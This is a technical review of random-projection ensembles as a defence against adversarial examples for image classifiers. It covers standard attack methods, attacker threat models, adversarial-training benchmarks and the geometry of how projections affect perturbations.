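# Ensembles of Networks Trained on Random Projections as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples

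## Adversarial examples, random projections and what an attacker may know

A random-projection ensemble is a group of classifiers that receive the same input through different random linear maps, usually into spaces of fewer dimensions, and then vote on its label. Researchers first built them to classify high-dimensional data accurately and with little computation. Since 2016 several groups have also tried them as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network mislabels them. The idea is that an alteration computed against one network may lose its effect after multiplication by a random matrix, or may fool too few members to change the result of the vote. Whether this works depends a great deal on what the attacker knows about the matrices, so the kinds of attacker need defining as carefully as the defence.

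### Perturbations and budgets

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved the input values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon".

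Write the image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers and the perturbation as $\delta$, so that the network receives $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, and three measures of size are in common use:

- the $L_\infty$ norm, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value;
- the $L_2$ norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change;
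- the $L_0$ "norm" is the number of values that change at all, by however much.

Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. The images in CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d=3072$. The usual $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$, more than three times the $L_2$ budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly use on the same images.

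Changes this small matter because their effects add up across pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear classifier with weights $w$, whose output moves by $w\cdot\delta$ under a perturbation $\delta$. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can increase the output most by choosing $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the image has $d$ pixels, the output then moves by $\epsilon md$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions cancel on average. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

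Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they run attacks and measure the share of inputs still labelled correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this measured share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist.

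### Four ways to compute a perturbation

Training a network $f$ reduces its loss $L(f(x),y)$ on inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. Most attacks use the gradient of this loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_xL$. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss and the rate at which the loss rises.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that spends the whole budget:

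$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(f(x),y)\big).$$

To force a particular wrong label $t$, an attacker instead subtracts the sign of the gradient computed for $t$. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this variant alongside the untargeted one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that the method was designed for speed. It does not try to find the smallest perturbation that works, and its single straight step can miss mistakes that a curved path would reach.

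Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, usually from a random starting point inside the budget, and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(f(x^t),y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi$, which is unrelated to random projections, moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the result depends on the starting point by restarting PGD 100,000 times around each of five images from each of two datasets. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment used ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so its results are less reassuring for a defence whose construction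 makes the gradients uninformative.

DeepFool searches for a perturbation with a small $L_2$ norm. It approximates the classifier near $x$ as linear, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. For a two-class network whose boundary lies at $f(x)=0$, each step is $-f(x)\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a single objective, the size of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times a penalty that falls as the network's output moves towards the wrong label. A larger $c$ gives more weight to secure misclassification and less to keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner gave versions for several norms. *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi, 2021) uses the $L_\infty$ version in its experiments.

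This difference of aim affects how well a perturbation works on a second network. FGSM and PGD increase the loss as far as the perturbation limit allows. DeepFool stops just past the first network's boundary, as does the Carlini-Wagner attack unless the attacker sets a margin. A second network with a slightly different boundary may well label such an input correctly even without a defence.

### What the attacker knows

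The weakest attacker here has no access to the defended model. This attacker computes adversarial examples on another network and submits them to the defended model, which is called a transferred attack. Mądry and colleagues assume that the attacker roughly knows the defended model's architecture and training data. In tests of projection defences, the other network is often the baseline network, trained on unprojected images.

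A grey-box attacker knows the design and the training data but lacks some secret, such as the projection matrices. This attacker can draw new matrices, train another ensemble with them and attack that copy. A grey-box attack can therefore be a transfer attack from an unusually good substitute, which a test that transfers examples only from the baseline network does not cover.

A query attacker sends chosen inputs to the defended model and reads the labels or probabilities it returns. By comparing the outputs for neighbouring inputs, the attacker can estimate which changes help cause a misclassification. Keeping the projection matrices secret does not prevent this, because the outputs already depend on them, so what matters in practice is how many queries the attack needs. Many papers call both transferred and query attacks "black-box", which hides the difference between them.

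A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including every weight and projection matrix, and can compute gradients through it. An adaptive attacker also designs the attack around the particular defence, which takes effort as well as knowledge. An attacker who has all the weights but runs standard PGD may fail because of problems that a day's thought would have fixed.

A defence can resist a transferred attack and still fail against a white-box one because the two attacks follow different gradients. Let $g$ be the network on which the attacker computes the perturbation and $f$ the defended one, and let $g_i$ and $f_i$ be the entries of their loss gradients at pixel $i$. For small $\epsilon$, an FGSM step computed on $g$ raises the loss of $f$ by about $\epsilon\sum_i\mathrm{sign}(g_i)f_i$, while a step computed on $f$ itself raises it by about $\epsilon\sum_i|f_i|$. The terms have the same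 sizes in both sums, but in the first sum they are negative wherever the two gradients disagree in sign. If all the $|f_i|$ are equal and the signs agree at 60% of the pixels, the transferred step achieves 60 − 40 = 20% of the white-box increase. The defended network could therefore resist the transferred attack while being exactly as fragile as the baseline, because different perturbations raise its loss. Training on projected inputs could plausibly produce this difference.

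Goodfellow and colleagues' measurements show that a transfer test can greatly overstate robustness. They used FGSM at $\epsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed on itself, but only 40.9% of those computed on an adversarially trained network of the same kind. Judged by the transfer test alone, the ordinary network would have had 59% robust accuracy, even though it had no defence. The gap also appears in networks with a working defence. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 64% accuracy under transferred attacks and 46% under their strongest white-box attack.

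White-box attacks do not always cause more errors than transferred ones, however. On the adversarially trained network in the same MNIST experiment, examples transferred from the ordinary network caused slightly more errors (19.6%) than FGSM run on the network itself (17.9%). Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes the same pattern in networks trained on FGSM examples and attributes it to gradient masking, in which the mistakes remain but the gradient at the input no longer leads to them. An adaptive attack is needed in such cases.

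The public leaderboard RobustBench scores defences with AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks, and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack. A network containing a neural differential-equation block fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added examples transferred from the model it was based on. Another defence, which lets only the most active units in each layer pass on a signal, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after thirty restarts of Square Attack, a query method. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a randomised defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack separately, at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 89.32% under Square Attack alone, 49.10% under the best gradient attack, and 47.97% when the worst result from all four attacks was taken for each image. Testing with Square Attack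 alone would have made the model look much more robust than it was.

This history shaped the entry rules of *RobustBench*, in which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, make no random choices when they classify an input, and run no optimisation loop. They write that defences that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without becoming substantially more robust, but they make an exception for methods with a certificate, which is a proof covering every perturbation within a budget. An ensemble with fixed projection matrices can satisfy all three rules, but redrawing the matrices for each prediction breaks the rule against random choices.

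### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Any new defence has to stand comparison with adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For the current weights $\theta$, the inner part searches for the perturbation of each training image that most increases the loss, normally with PGD. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The two steps alternate throughout training.

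Goodfellow and colleagues' early version of adversarial training, which mixed clean and FGSM examples in equal parts, cut the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also ran two controls that are relevant to any defence built on randomness. Training with random noise barely helped against adversarial examples. The error was 86.2% with noise of size $\epsilon$ at every pixel and 90.4% with noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

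Defences have improved since then, but the improvement has taken a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10 at $L_\infty$ 8/255, RobustBench lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' method reaches 87.14% and 44.04%. The best entry, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. Its training used 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. MeanSparse, a later modification of the same network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its extra component reduced that to 73.10%.

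Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that more computing will close the remaining gap. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. Human volunteers in their small study also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had altered about a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. So 90% is probably a more sensible ceiling than 100% on this benchmark.

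Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and found the leaderboard models 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image takes about nine times as much compute per training step as ordinary training. There is therefore room for a defence that takes less compute or loses less clean accuracy. But the 73.71% figure is for white-box attacks at a stated budget, so a projection ensemble that keeps 75% accuracy under transferred attacks has not beaten it.

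### Random projections and ensembles

A Gaussian random projection multiplies an input $x\in\mathbb{R}^d$ by a $k\times d$ matrix $R$ whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. The result $Rx$ has $k$ entries, each a random weighted sum of all the pixels. This choice of variance preserves squared length on average, because each entry of $Rx$ has mean 0 and variance $\|x\|_2^2/k$, so the expected sum of the $k$ squared entries is $\|x\|_2^2$. In most of the defences, the designer draws $R$ once, before training, and keeps it fixed.

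Ensembles built on random projections are older than the study of adversarial examples. Tin Kam Ho's random subspace method of 1998 trained each tree of a decision forest on a random selection of the input features and combined the trees' outputs. Selecting features is a simple projection in which each row of the matrix picks out one coordinate. In 2009 Alon Schclar and Lior Rokach used random linear combinations of the features instead. The randomness made the members differ, which an ensemble needs in order to gain anything, and the lower dimension meant that each member took less computation to train. Timothy Cannings and Richard Samworth supplied a statistical theory in 2017. Their method draws projections in groups, keeps only the one with the lowest estimated error from each group, and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Under a condition on the boundary between the classes,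 they bounded the method's excess error by terms that do not involve the original dimension $d$, plus a term that vanishes as the number of projections grows. All this work was about accuracy on ordinary data, not on inputs chosen to cause errors.

The vote itself usually works on probabilities. Each member outputs a probability for every class, and the ensemble adds them up and picks the class with the largest total. In Carbone and colleagues' RP-Ensemble, which gives the original network $g$ a vote alongside $p$ members trained on projections, the predicted label is

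$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{p}p_j(y\mid R_jx)+p_g(y\mid x)\Big).$$

Dividing by $p+1$ would turn the sum into an average and leave the winner unchanged. Unlike a majority vote, the rule takes each member's confidence into account. Suppose there are two classes and three members, and two members give the correct class a probability of 0.55 while the third gives it 0.05. The correct class wins a majority vote two to one, but its probabilities add up to only 1.15, against 1.85 for the other class, so the ensemble chooses wrongly. Adversarial examples tend to produce this kind of confident mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues recorded an average confidence of 97.6% on the adversarial digits that one of their networks misclassified. They also found that different networks often make the same mistakes, and concluded that averaging several models gives no significant protection. Random projections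 are one attempt to make the members' mistakes less alike.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

For this to work the projected images must still carry enough information to classify, and the usual justification is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. In words, a random projection into a moderate number of dimensions nearly preserves the distances between points, and the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Carbone and colleagues state it for a set of $n$ points in $\mathbb{R}^d$, a distortion between 0 and 1/2, and $k>8\log n$ divided by the square of the distortion. With $\gamma$ for the distortion, to keep it apart from the attacker's budget, any two points $u$ and $v$ of the set satisfy

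$$P\big[(1-\gamma)\|u-v\|_2^2\le\|Ru-Rv\|_2^2\le(1+\gamma)\|u-v\|_2^2\big]\ \ge\ 1-2e^{-(\gamma^2-\gamma^3)k/4}.$$

The original dimension $d$ does not appear in the bound. With $k=100$ and $\gamma=0.4$, the squared distance between a given pair changes by at most 40% with a probability of at least 82%. To cover all pairs with one matrix, the standard argument adds up the failure probabilities, and the total drops below 1 only when $k$ exceeds $8\ln n/(\gamma^2-\gamma^3)$. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST and the same distortion, that means 917 dimensions, more than the 784 pixels in each image. On small images, then, the lemma supports the claim that most distances are roughly preserved, but not that a low-dimensional projection preserves them all. It also concerns Euclidean distance, whereas most attack budgets are in the $L_\infty$ norm.

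The probability in the lemma is over the draw of $R$, with $u$ and $v$ fixed beforehand. Ordinary test images meet that condition, and so does a perturbation that an attacker computes without information about $R$. A white-box attacker chooses $\delta$ after reading $R$, so the lemma gives no guarantee for that perturbation.

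## What a random projection does to a perturbation

The argument for random projections as a defence is geometric, and Carbone and colleagues took it largely from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values. Training teaches a network to label points on that surface but not points beside it, so a small step off the surface can change the label. The codimension is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the surface, and it counts the independent directions in which an attacker can step off. If handwritten digits form a 20-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions, the codimension is 764. Projecting the digits into 64 dimensions reduces it to 44, so a network trained on the projected digits should have far fewer directions that an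 attacker can exploit.

Decent evidence supports the steps about surfaces and spare dimensions, with some qualifications, but the conclusion about projections doesn't follow from them. A random projection mixes the off-surface part of a perturbation with everything else rather than removing it, and the effect then depends on whether the attacker knows the matrix.

### Surfaces and spare dimensions

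Images clearly have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, although nobody knows exactly how many. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) applied three estimators to the usual datasets. They got about 13, 15 and 38 dimensions for MNIST, and about 28, 32 and 9 for CIFAR-10, so the estimators disagree on which dataset has fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a single CIFAR-10 class has roughly 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method. They note that the nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the true dimension.

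These are dimensions of a curved surface, and a flat subspace needs more dimensions to contain it. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi found that 90% of the variance fits into 86 dimensions for MNIST and 98 for CIFAR-10, and 95% fits into 153 and 216. All of these are small compared with the full input dimensions, which are 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

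Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that most FGSM perturbations pointed away from the surface in an experiment on two concentric circles, one for each class, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. They measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal space, which is the set of directions perpendicular to the circle. The share of perturbations within 10° of the normal space was 88% at a codimension of 1, 97% at 10, 96% at 100 and 93% at 500.

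Those percentages need to be compared with chance, because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a given curve. A random direction comes within 10° of the normal space 11% of the time at codimension 1, about 41% at codimension 10, 92% at codimension 100 and more than 99.9% at codimension 500. The experiment is therefore good evidence in low dimensions but no evidence in the highest, where the attack was slightly less perpendicular than random noise would have been.

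Melamed and colleagues projected the MNIST images onto 32 principal components, so that every image lay in a 32-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space, and trained a three-layer network on them. They then attacked 200 images with perturbations inside the subspace, perturbations perpendicular to it, and unrestricted perturbations. When the first layer started from smaller random weights, the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, but the size needed inside the subspace barely changed. The unrestricted attack must therefore have been relying on the perpendicular directions.

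Their theory explains why those directions are weak. It concerns a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training images, which has no component perpendicular to the data. The perpendicular part of the weights therefore keeps its random starting value. This leftover part has no effect on the training images, but an attacker can push on it. Let $\ell$ be the codimension and $a$ the fraction of units active at the input. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient has a length of at least

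$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2d}}.$$

When $\ell$ is large compared with the number of units, some perpendicular perturbation of length at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/\ell}$ provably changes the label.

Haldar and colleagues object that this mechanism depends on stopping the training early. If training went on indefinitely, the trained weights would grow without limit and what remained of the starting weights would become negligible. In their model, each cluster of data has a small random shift in every dimension, and the network learns to use these shifts, so the weakness survives full training. As the codimension grows, their upper bound on the off-surface perturbation needed to fool the network falls to zero in the $L_\infty$ norm but levels off in $L_2$. Smaller starting weights helped only slightly in their simulations, which favours their account. Real training does stop early, however,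 so both mechanisms could be at work.

Some adversarial examples, however, stay on the surface. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied data on concentric high-dimensional spheres. They proved that, for any classifier, the overall error rate limits the average distance to the nearest mistake, so even a very low error rate puts mistakes close to most points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that these were 499-dimensional spheres in 500 dimensions, so there was only one direction off the surface and the weakness had some other source. According to Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), other researchers regard on-surface adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors. A defence against off-surface perturbations would leave these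 errors in place.

Several experiments support the next step in the argument, that more spare dimensions make a network more fragile. Networks trained on the two circles became steadily easier to attack as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added dimensions. The effect also depends on the type of learner. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, labelled the same adversarial examples almost perfectly at every codimension. This was a transferred attack, computed on the networks, and an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it on MNIST. But they also proved that such a classifier is robust at any codimension if the training points cover the surface densely enough.

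With real images, the choice of norm matters considerably. Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 320 × 320 pixels. One estimate of the images' intrinsic dimension stayed between 29 and 31, while the networks became more fragile under $L_\infty$ attacks as resolution increased. But the largest images have 25 times as many values as the smallest, so the same $L_\infty$ budget allows a perturbation five times as long in $L_2$. They also padded MNIST digits with a grey border, which adds dimensions without adding information. In that test, the $L_2$ perturbation needed to fool the network also shrank, then levelled off.

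Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, ran the largest test, with 192 networks on three image collections at four resolutions. For each network, they found the smallest perturbation that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, measured as the mean squared change per value. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on photographs of vegetable seeds, this fell from $2.42\times10^{-4}$ at 64 × 64 pixels to $4.32\times10^{-5}$ at 400 × 400. The number of values grew 39-fold over the same range, so the total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from about 1.7 to 4.6. Higher resolution therefore made the attack easier relative to the size of the image, but not in absolute length. The paper leaves open whether geometry or network architecture is the cause.

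Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also undermined an older explanation for the trend. Some theorists had argued from the concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in high-dimensional spaces to gather close to every sufficiently large set. If each class spread smoothly over the cube of possible images, almost every image would lie near a decision boundary. The researchers fitted a box around each class at resolutions up to 96 × 96 and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially with the number of values in an image. They had to enlarge each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, crops and similar changes, so the figures are approximate. With volumes this small, though, the theoretical lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example falls below zero and is uninformative.

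Even if spare dimensions are the cause, removing most of them may help very little. Melamed and colleagues' bound depends on the codimension $\ell$ through the factor $\sqrt{d/\ell}$, which is already close to its minimum of 1 when most dimensions are spare. For a 20-dimensional subspace, the factor is $\sqrt{784/764}\approx1.01$ in pixel space and $\sqrt{64/44}\approx1.21$ after projection into 64 dimensions. With the rest of the bound fixed, the projection would raise the bound on the length of the attacker's perturbation by only 19%. The factor becomes large only when the projected dimension $k$ is close to the dimension of the data.

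### An attacker who does not know the matrix

Suppose the attacker computes $\delta$ on the baseline network and knows nothing about $R$. Then $R$ preserves the squared length of $\delta$ on average, as it does for any vector fixed in advance. The ratio $\|R\delta\|_2^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$ is the average of $k$ squared standard normal variables, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/k}$. For $k=64$ this is 0.18, and the length of the perturbation typically changes by less than a tenth.

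By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, the distance between an image of a 3 and an image of an 8 behaves in the same way, so the perturbation keeps its size relative to the differences the member has to recognise. Rescaling $R$ does not change this. With rows of unit length, the projection would shrink both a typical perturbation and the images by a factor of $\sqrt{k/d}$. Any gain against transferred attacks must therefore come from the members having learned functions that respond to different perturbations.

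A random projection can turn part of an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ into random noise. Split $\delta$ into a part inside the subspace spanned by the images and a part perpendicular to it. A Gaussian matrix $R$ maps perpendicular vectors to statistically independent ones, so the projection of the perpendicular part is independent of the projected images. The member's training depended on $R$ only through those projected images, so the perpendicular part reaches the member as Gaussian noise, unrelated to anything it has learned. Where the baseline network received a perturbation in a direction to which it was especially sensitive, the member receives one of about the same length in a random direction. Networks usually tolerate random noise far better than adversarial perturbations.

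This does not happen to the part of $\delta$ inside the image subspace. That part moves the image towards other images, and an ensemble member that has learned the same task will tend to react as the baseline does.

This effect may not need a projection. On Melamed and colleagues' account, two ordinary networks with different random starting weights also have different leftovers, so a perpendicular perturbation computed on one should act like noise on the other. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues observed that adversarial examples do transfer between ordinary networks, which suggests that much of what transfers lies in directions to which the networks respond similarly. A fair test of a projected member would compare it with a second network trained separately on unprojected images, as well as with the network on which the attacker computed the examples.

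Projection also gives an off-surface perturbation a component along the surface of projected images that the member receives. Suppose the original images lie in a flat subspace of dimension $m$, with $m<k$. In pixel space, a perturbation perpendicular to that subspace has no component in it. After projection, an average share $m/k$ of the perturbation's squared length lies in the subspace of projected images. For $m=20$ and $k=64$ the share is 31%, and once $k$ is no larger than $m$ it is 100%. No spare directions remain at that point, because projection makes every off-surface change resemble a change of picture.

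### An attacker who knows the matrix

The rows of $R$ span a $k$-dimensional subspace, the row space. Any change $\delta$ perpendicular to the row space satisfies $R\delta=0$, so it has no effect on the member. If a perturbation is chosen without knowledge of $R$, on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length lies in the row space, or 8.2% for $d=784$ and $k=64$. To preserve length on average, $R$ has to multiply the squared length of that part by $d/k$. An attacker who knows $R$ can put the whole perturbation into the row space, where $R$ lengthens it by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}=3.5$.

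The best direction does slightly better. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, which for $R$ is the maximum of $v^{\top}Ru$ over unit vectors $u$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and $v$ in $\mathbb{R}^k$. Compare this with the maximum of

$$\frac{a\cdot u+b\cdot v}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of $d$ and $k$ independent standard normal variables. Take any two pairs, $(u,v)$ and $(u',v')$. The expected squared difference between the two values of the second expression exceeds that for the first by $2(1-u\cdot u')(1-v\cdot v')/k$, which is never negative. By the Sudakov-Fernique inequality, a standard comparison result for Gaussian variables, the second expression then has the larger expected maximum. That maximum is $(\|a\|_2+\|b\|_2)/\sqrt{k}$, and its mean is at most

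$$\frac{\sqrt d+\sqrt k}{\sqrt k}=1+\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

For large matrices the largest singular value is close to this limit, about 4.5 for $k=64$ and 2.4 for $k=400$. A perturbation chosen without knowledge of $R$ is stretched by a factor of 1 on average. An attacker may not want to use exactly the most stretched direction, because the member may not be sensitive to it. But when $k$ is well below $d$, nearly every direction in the row space is stretched a lot. For $k=64$ the smallest stretch in the row space is around 2.5.

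The difference between the row space and the whole space also affects a proof by Carbone and colleagues for their second method, RP-Regularizer, which trains a single network with an added penalty based on random projections. Their appendix gives $d/k$ as the average factor by which $R$ multiplies squared length. This is right for vectors in the row space, but for a vector fixed in advance the factor is 1. They then extend the result by bounding the chance that an image lies far from its orthogonal projection onto the row space. For $k=64$, their bound gives a chance of about 1 in 70,000 that the projection loses more than half of the squared length. With $d=784$, the projection loses about 92%, so the actual chance is close to 1. The proof assumes that every angle between an image and a random direction is equally likely, but in high dimensions nearly all such angles are close to 90°. The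 experiments on RP-Ensemble do not depend on this proof.

For an $L_\infty$ budget, the relevant quantity is the $L_1$ norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove that for a linear classifier, the $L_p$ norm of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary equals the absolute value of the classifier's output divided by the $L_q$ norm of its weights, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For $p=\infty$, this gives $q=1$.

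Let $s$ be the gradient of a member's loss with respect to its own $k$ inputs. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $R^{\top}s$. If $s$ is independent of $R$, each of the $d$ entries is normal with variance $\|s\|_2^2/k$, and the mean absolute value of such a variable is $\|s\|_2\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$. Adding up the entries gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R^{\top}s\|_1=d\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi k}}\;\|s\|_2 .$$

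With $d=784$ this is about 78 times $\|s\|_2$ for $k=64$ and 31 times for $k=400$. So if two members are equally steep in their own projected spaces, the one with the lower dimension is easier to attack through the pixels. Lowering the dimension can help only if training there produces a flatter function, and we can't tell from the geometry alone whether it does.

By contrast, a perturbation that moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in directions unrelated to the member changes the loss by a random amount with standard deviation $\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}\,\|s\|_2$. The known-matrix attack is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, which is independent of $k$ and equals about 22 for MNIST and 44 for CIFAR-10. A transferred perturbation is usually partly aligned with the member's gradient, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

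An $L_2$ attacker loses nothing by staying in a member's row space, because the member's pixel gradient already lies entirely there. Godfrey and colleagues tested a different case. They restricted PGD to random subspaces of the input to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose gradient spread over all the pixels, so the restriction removed most of it. Success depended on $\epsilon(\dim V/d)^{1/q}$, where $V$ is the subspace open to the attacker, and dropped significantly only when $V$ had less than about a tenth of the dimensions. Applying this scaling to a member, which responds to only $k$ directions, would wrongly imply that the attacker needs $\sqrt{784/64}=3.5$ times the usual budget.

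$R$ acts as a first layer of random, untrained weights applied to the pixels. Melamed and colleagues attribute vulnerability to perturbations off the data surface to such weights. If $s$ is independent of $R$ and the images lie in an 86-dimensional subspace, an average of 89% of the squared length of $R^{\top}s$ is perpendicular to the images. Their two remedies, smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights, shrink the random components left over from initialization while training continues to adjust the useful weights. Neither remedy works on a fixed $R$, because scaling $R$ down also scales down the projected images.

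Salvatore and colleagues' work gives another reason to doubt that projection improves robustness. They studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, and across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the set had fewer dimensions. They explain this with a toy model in which the set is a random ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid gains dimensions, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. For an ensemble member trained on a projection, the set must have many dimensions, because adding any change with $R\delta=0$ to an input leaves the output the same. With $d=784$ and $k=64$, the set extends freely in 720 directions, up to the limits on pixel values. If their correlation also holds for projected networks, which they did not test,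 the dimensions that projection adds to the set would be associated with lower robust accuracy.

### Several projections at once

An ensemble is harder to attack because a single perturbation of the pixels has to work after projection by several matrices. The added difficulty depends on the total number of dimensions the members use. The following calculation illustrates this under a simple assumption and is not a published result.

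Suppose an ensemble has $p$ members with independent $k\times d$ projection matrices, where $pk<d$. The attacker wants a particular projected perturbation $\eta_j$ for each member $j$, and all the $\eta_j$ have the same length. Stacking the matrices gives a $pk\times d$ matrix $A$, and stacking the $\eta_j$ gives a vector $\eta$. The input perturbation $\delta$ must then satisfy $A\delta=\eta$. This system has fewer equations than unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions, and the shortest has squared length $\eta^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}\eta$.

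To find the average of this, write $A=G/\sqrt k$, where the entries of $G$ are standard normal variables. A diagonal entry of $(GG^{\top})^{-1}$ is 1 divided by the squared distance between one row of $G$ and the span of the other $pk-1$ rows. That squared distance is a sum of $d-pk+1$ squared standard normal variables. The reciprocal of a sum of $\nu$ such squares has mean $1/(\nu-2)$, which gives $1/(d-pk-1)$ here. The off-diagonal entries average zero, because flipping the sign of a row flips their sign without changing the distribution. Since $\|\eta\|_2^2$ is $p$ times the squared length of one member's perturbation,

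$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2=\frac{pk}{d-pk-1}\,\|\eta_1\|_2^2 .$$

For $d=784$ and $k=64$ the square root of the factor gives the typical length of the pixel perturbation relative to the perturbation that each member receives:

| Members, $p$ | Dimensions used, $pk$ | Relative length |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 64 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 192 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 384 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 576 | 1.67 |
| 12 | 768 | 7.16 |

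With one member, the attacker can produce a projected perturbation more than three times as long as the change to the pixels. With six, a pixel perturbation about as long as each $\eta_j$ gives every member exactly the $\eta_j$ meant for it. If each member were as robust in its own space as the baseline is in pixel space, using six projections would only raise the $L_2$ perturbation the attacker needs back to the size needed against the baseline.

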